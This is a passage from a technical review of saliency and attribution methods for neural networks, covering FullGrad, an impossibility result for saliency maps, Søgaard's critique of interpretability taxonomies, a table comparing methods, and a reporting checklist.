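- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as nearby.
- The conservation rule determines what quantity the method passes back and divides.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. Their five choices describe Shapley values and integrated gradients well, but not every gradient method. The plain gradient has no reference, path or conservation rule, and guided backpropagation changes the backward pass without conserving anything. In a later table linking "hidden choices" to failures, they have to add modified backpropagation as a further choice.

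### Bias gradients and FullGrad

Near a given input, a ReLU network is a linear function w · x + b, where b combines the effects of all the network's biases. The input gradient is w, so it leaves out b. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which using b alone gave more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1%.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, therefore divide a ReLU network's output between its inputs and its biases:

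f(x) = Σ over i of x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ over k of b_k · ∂f/∂b_k

The first sum is gradient times input, and the terms of the second are the bias gradients. In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the output at (2, 0.5) is 1. The outer bias gets all of it and the inputs get zero. The inputs also get zero under the epsilon rule.

Srinivas and Fleuret use a one-input version of this function to argue that crediting the biases is better than choosing a baseline. The result is exact, but it does not show how much x1 and x2 each raised the output.

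Other activation functions need an extra term, σ(z) − z · σ′(z), which acts as an implicit bias and equals 0.5 for the sigmoid at z = 0. The running averages in batch normalisation also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that these were often much larger than the explicit biases.

In a convolutional layer, each filter applies its bias at every position, so the bias gradients of a channel form a map. FullGrad combines these maps into one:

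S = ψ(x · ∇f) + Σ over layers l and channels c of ψ(B_lc)

Here x · ∇f is gradient times input for each pixel, and B_lc is the map of bias gradients for one channel. The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. Because of the rescaling, a channel whose largest bias gradient is 0.001 counts as much as one whose largest is 10. FullGrad also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

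The finished map therefore does not satisfy completeness, although the decomposition behind it does. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly say that FullGrad's scores satisfy completeness exactly. Their printed formula adds the total for the biases to every feature's score, so the scores in the example are (1, 1), which sum to twice the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad on ImageNet by blacking out the lowest-ranked pixels, and on CIFAR-100 with a remove-and-retrain test. It did better than the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM on both. But it did poorly at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, a task that requires signed scores. Omitting the absolute values and rescaling from FullGrad's processing improved the digit results but worsened the other two. The results therefore depend on this processing as well as on the bias gradients.

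### Why one map cannot do both jobs

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that a saliency map cannot, in general, have two desirable properties at once. The first, weak dependence, requires the map to stay the same throughout any region where the network is linear. The second, a loose form of completeness, requires the map and the input to be enough to calculate the output.

The proof relies on the fact that a linear function of D features has D weights and one bias, while a map has only D scores. Some different functions must therefore have the same map, at least if the map varies continuously with the weights and bias. With one feature, for example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 3 both have the gradient 2, so the gradient and x are not enough to recover the output. Networks without biases are an exception.

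Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it cannot satisfy weak dependence. Suppose a function equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. The gradient is (3, 1) at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second, so the more important feature changes from x2 to x1.

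Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. It is a fault if the scores are meant to measure sensitivity, but not if they are meant to divide the output among the inputs, because more of the path to (4, 4) lies where x1 has the larger slope. The theorem is a good reason for a classification to distinguish sensitivity from contribution.

### Søgaard's critique

*Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2021) examined ten classification schemes and concluded that every one was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys classified four of them inconsistently: relevance propagation, LIME, TCAV (which explains predictions through human concepts) and influence functions (which trace predictions to training examples).

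Six methods are a small sample, and surveys can differ because they define their terms differently. Inconsistency within one scheme is a more serious problem. For example, one scheme has separate classes for attention-based explanations and rule discovery. The first class is based on a part of the model and the second on a form of explanation, so a method that extracts rules from attention weights belongs to both.

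Søgaard instead classifies methods along two axes. A method is global if it fits parameters to a sample of data, and local otherwise. It is backward if it sends gradients or relevance scores back through the network, and forward otherwise. The plain gradient, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT are all local and backward.

LIME does not fit these definitions well. It trains a linear model on altered copies of the input, which would make it global, but Søgaard lists it as local and forward. He seems to call such methods local because they need only one real input, which is a different criterion.

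Søgaard also infers that a method in one of the four classes cannot be equivalent to a method in another. SmoothGrad and C-LIME are a counterexample if C-LIME is classed as forward, like LIME, because the two give the same scores in expectation for models without jumps. Different computations can produce the same scores, so a scheme that sorts methods by their computations cannot rule out equivalence.

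He also concludes that only global methods can be unfaithful. Local methods, he argues, only report quantities, which people can then misinterpret. By this definition, guided backpropagation could not be unfaithful, even though its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. The definition attributes the problem to the user instead of the method, but the user still needs to know whether the map reflects what the model learned.

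### "Visualisation method"

Søgaard argues that methods should not be classified by the form of their explanations, because form is independent of the method. LIME's results, for instance, can take the form of coefficients, rules, dataset statistics or pictures.

The methods support this premise. Grundy's gene rankings used gradient times input and did not need an image, while occlusion produces heatmaps without a gradient.

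But form's independence from computation is a reason to record it separately rather than leave it out. Søgaard's own two axes are meant to be independent of each other. Problems arise when a scheme puts form and computation in the same list, as the field guide by Ras and colleagues does with visualisation and distillation. LIME counts as distillation there even when its output is visual, such as highlighted regions of a photograph.

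Form also matters to the people who read explanations. *Saliency Maps* lists as a strength that people can take in a picture quickly. In the study by Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, eye doctors judged the same scores differently depending on how the researchers displayed them. These are good reasons to choose a display carefully and describe it, but they apply to any method that gives each pixel a score.

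Some differences in the form of an explanation belong in a classification of methods. Feature scores, decision trees and artificial images from activation maximisation contain different information, so none can be redrawn as another. "Attribution method" is a more useful name than "visualisation method" for a method that produces scores, and "visualisation" can describe how the scores are displayed.

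### "Model-specific"

The label "model-specific" covers both what access a method needs and which models it works for. The plain gradient, CAM and Tree SHAP are all model-specific in the usual sense, but they differ in these respects. The plain gradient needs access to a model's derivatives, but it works for models as different as Gaussian process classifiers and transformers. CAM also needs internal access, and it works only for networks with a particular final structure. Tree SHAP works only for tree models and uses no gradients.

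Sarpong and Commey partly separate the two questions by describing gradient methods as specific to differentiable models and the CAM family as specific to convolutional networks.

Søgaard objects that what counts as model-specific changes as new models appear. He asks how to classify a method that works for all known models but not for all possible ones. If everyone stopped using decision trees, gradient methods would seem less model-specific, even though the methods had not changed. Describing a method by the access it needs avoids this problem, because a gradient method needs derivatives whichever models are popular.

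### The methods compared

The next table lists separately the properties that the schemes combine. "Implicit zero" means the method multiplies by an input or activation and so treats a value of zero as absence.

| Method | Where the derivative is taken | Backward rule changed? | What is averaged | Baseline | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input | No | Nothing | None | Input gradient |
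| Gradient times input | Input | No | Nothing | Implicit zero | Input gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies of the input | No | Gradients over the copies | None | Input gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Points between baseline and input | No | Gradients along the path | Chosen by the user | Input gradient |
| DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | Input | Yes, at each ReLU | Nothing | None | Every ReLU unit |
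| Relevance propagation | Input | Yes, but the epsilon rule has no effect at a ReLU | Nothing | Implicit zero | Every layer |
| DeepLIFT | Input | Yes, at each activation function | Nothing | Chosen by the user | Every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Inner layer | No | Gradients over positions in a channel | Implicit zero | One inner layer |
| HiResCAM | Inner layer | No | Nothing | Implicit zero | One inner layer |
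| FullGrad | Input and biases | No | Nothing | Implicit zero | Every layer with a bias |
| Occlusion | Nowhere | – | Nothing | Replacement value | Outputs |
| LIME | Nowhere | – | Outputs, through a linear fit | Replacement value | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Nowhere | – | Outputs, through a linear fit | Replacement value | Outputs |

Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LIME show how far the schemes diverge:

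| Scheme | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ras and colleagues | Visualisation | Visualisation | Distillation |
| Wang and colleagues | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Outside the scheme |
| *Saliency Maps*, by computation | Gradient-based | Gradient-based | Perturbation-based |
| *Saliency Maps*, by baseline | Gradient-only | Path-attribution | Path-attribution |
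| Sarpong and Commey | CAM family | Path-based | Perturbation or surrogate |
| Søgaard | Local, backward | Local, backward | Local, forward |

Grad-CAM's place in the last row follows from Søgaard's definitions. His scheme, the field guide and the first division in *Saliency Maps* all group integrated gradients with Grad-CAM, because both need gradients. The chapter's second division groups integrated gradients with LIME, because both compare the input with something else. Neither grouping is wrong, since they sort methods by different properties. Sarpong and Commey have two entries for LIME because they list it under perturbation in one table and give surrogates a separate row in another.

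### Choosing a method

The baseline division in *Saliency Maps* is the most useful starting point for choosing a method, because it roughly separates sensitivity from contribution. The access column in the table above then narrows the choice. Someone who can reach a loan model only through a web service could use KernelSHAP or LIME to learn what each feature contributed to a decision. Someone who has the weights of an image classifier could use the plain gradient or SmoothGrad to see which pixels it is most sensitive to.

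The four classes of Wang and colleagues are better suited to following how gradient methods developed. Their plain class contains both the plain gradient, which gave (3, 20) for the price of the flat, and gradient times input, which gave (300, 40). A user who knows only the class can't tell whether a method measures the output's sensitivity to each input or each input's contribution to the output.

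### Predicting failures

The broad classes are not detailed enough to predict how a method might fail. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation are in the same class in two of the schemes, but only the plain gradient passed the original randomisation tests. The relevant difference is that guided backpropagation changes the backward rule.

We can predict another failure from the baseline column. *Saliency Maps* describes an experiment in which Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's bias to compensate, which left the predictions and gradients unchanged. A similar shift can change the attributions for the model of the flat's price, 3 × floor area + 20 × number of bathrooms. If we record floor area as the number of square metres above 50, the model needs an extra bias of 150 to give the same prices. The gradient is still (3, 20),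 but gradient times input changes from (300, 40) to (150, 40), because a recorded floor area of zero now means 50 square metres.

Sarpong and Commey also link failures to assumptions. For example, they connect saturation to gradients near zero and unstable comparisons to the choice of baseline. But their summary of failures omits the loss of class information under positive-only propagation rules, which Sixt and colleagues demonstrated. It also lists unrealistic inputs as a problem for LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and occlusion but not for integrated gradients, although one of the survey's diagrams shows that method's straight path leaving the region of real data.

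### Reporting results

For reporting, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training and the output being explained |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, how features are grouped and how the scores are displayed |
| R3 | The baseline or reference distribution |
| R4 | The value function or perturbation distribution |
| R5 | The path or sampling design |
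| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not |
| R7 | The approximation, random seeds and uncertainty |
| R8 | The result of a randomisation test |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | Known failures that could apply |

The first two items cover details that are easy to leave out, such as whether a map explains a logit or a probability and whether it drops the signs. Sarpong and Commey's own example for an image classifier specifies the logit, a blurred baseline and 200 integration steps. For R2, however, it specifies only that the features are pixels, not how the scores are displayed.

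Researchers can also use the classification schemes to work out why two methods disagree. They should first check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. They should then compare the value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error. They should report a substantive disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, and it fits some methods better than others. The conservation rule is one of their five choices, but no item lists it by name, and none covers the layer at which a method takes its gradients. Studies that use relevance propagation should state the rule for each type of layer, since the epsilon and z⁺ rules can give very different maps. Studies that use Grad-CAM should name the layer.
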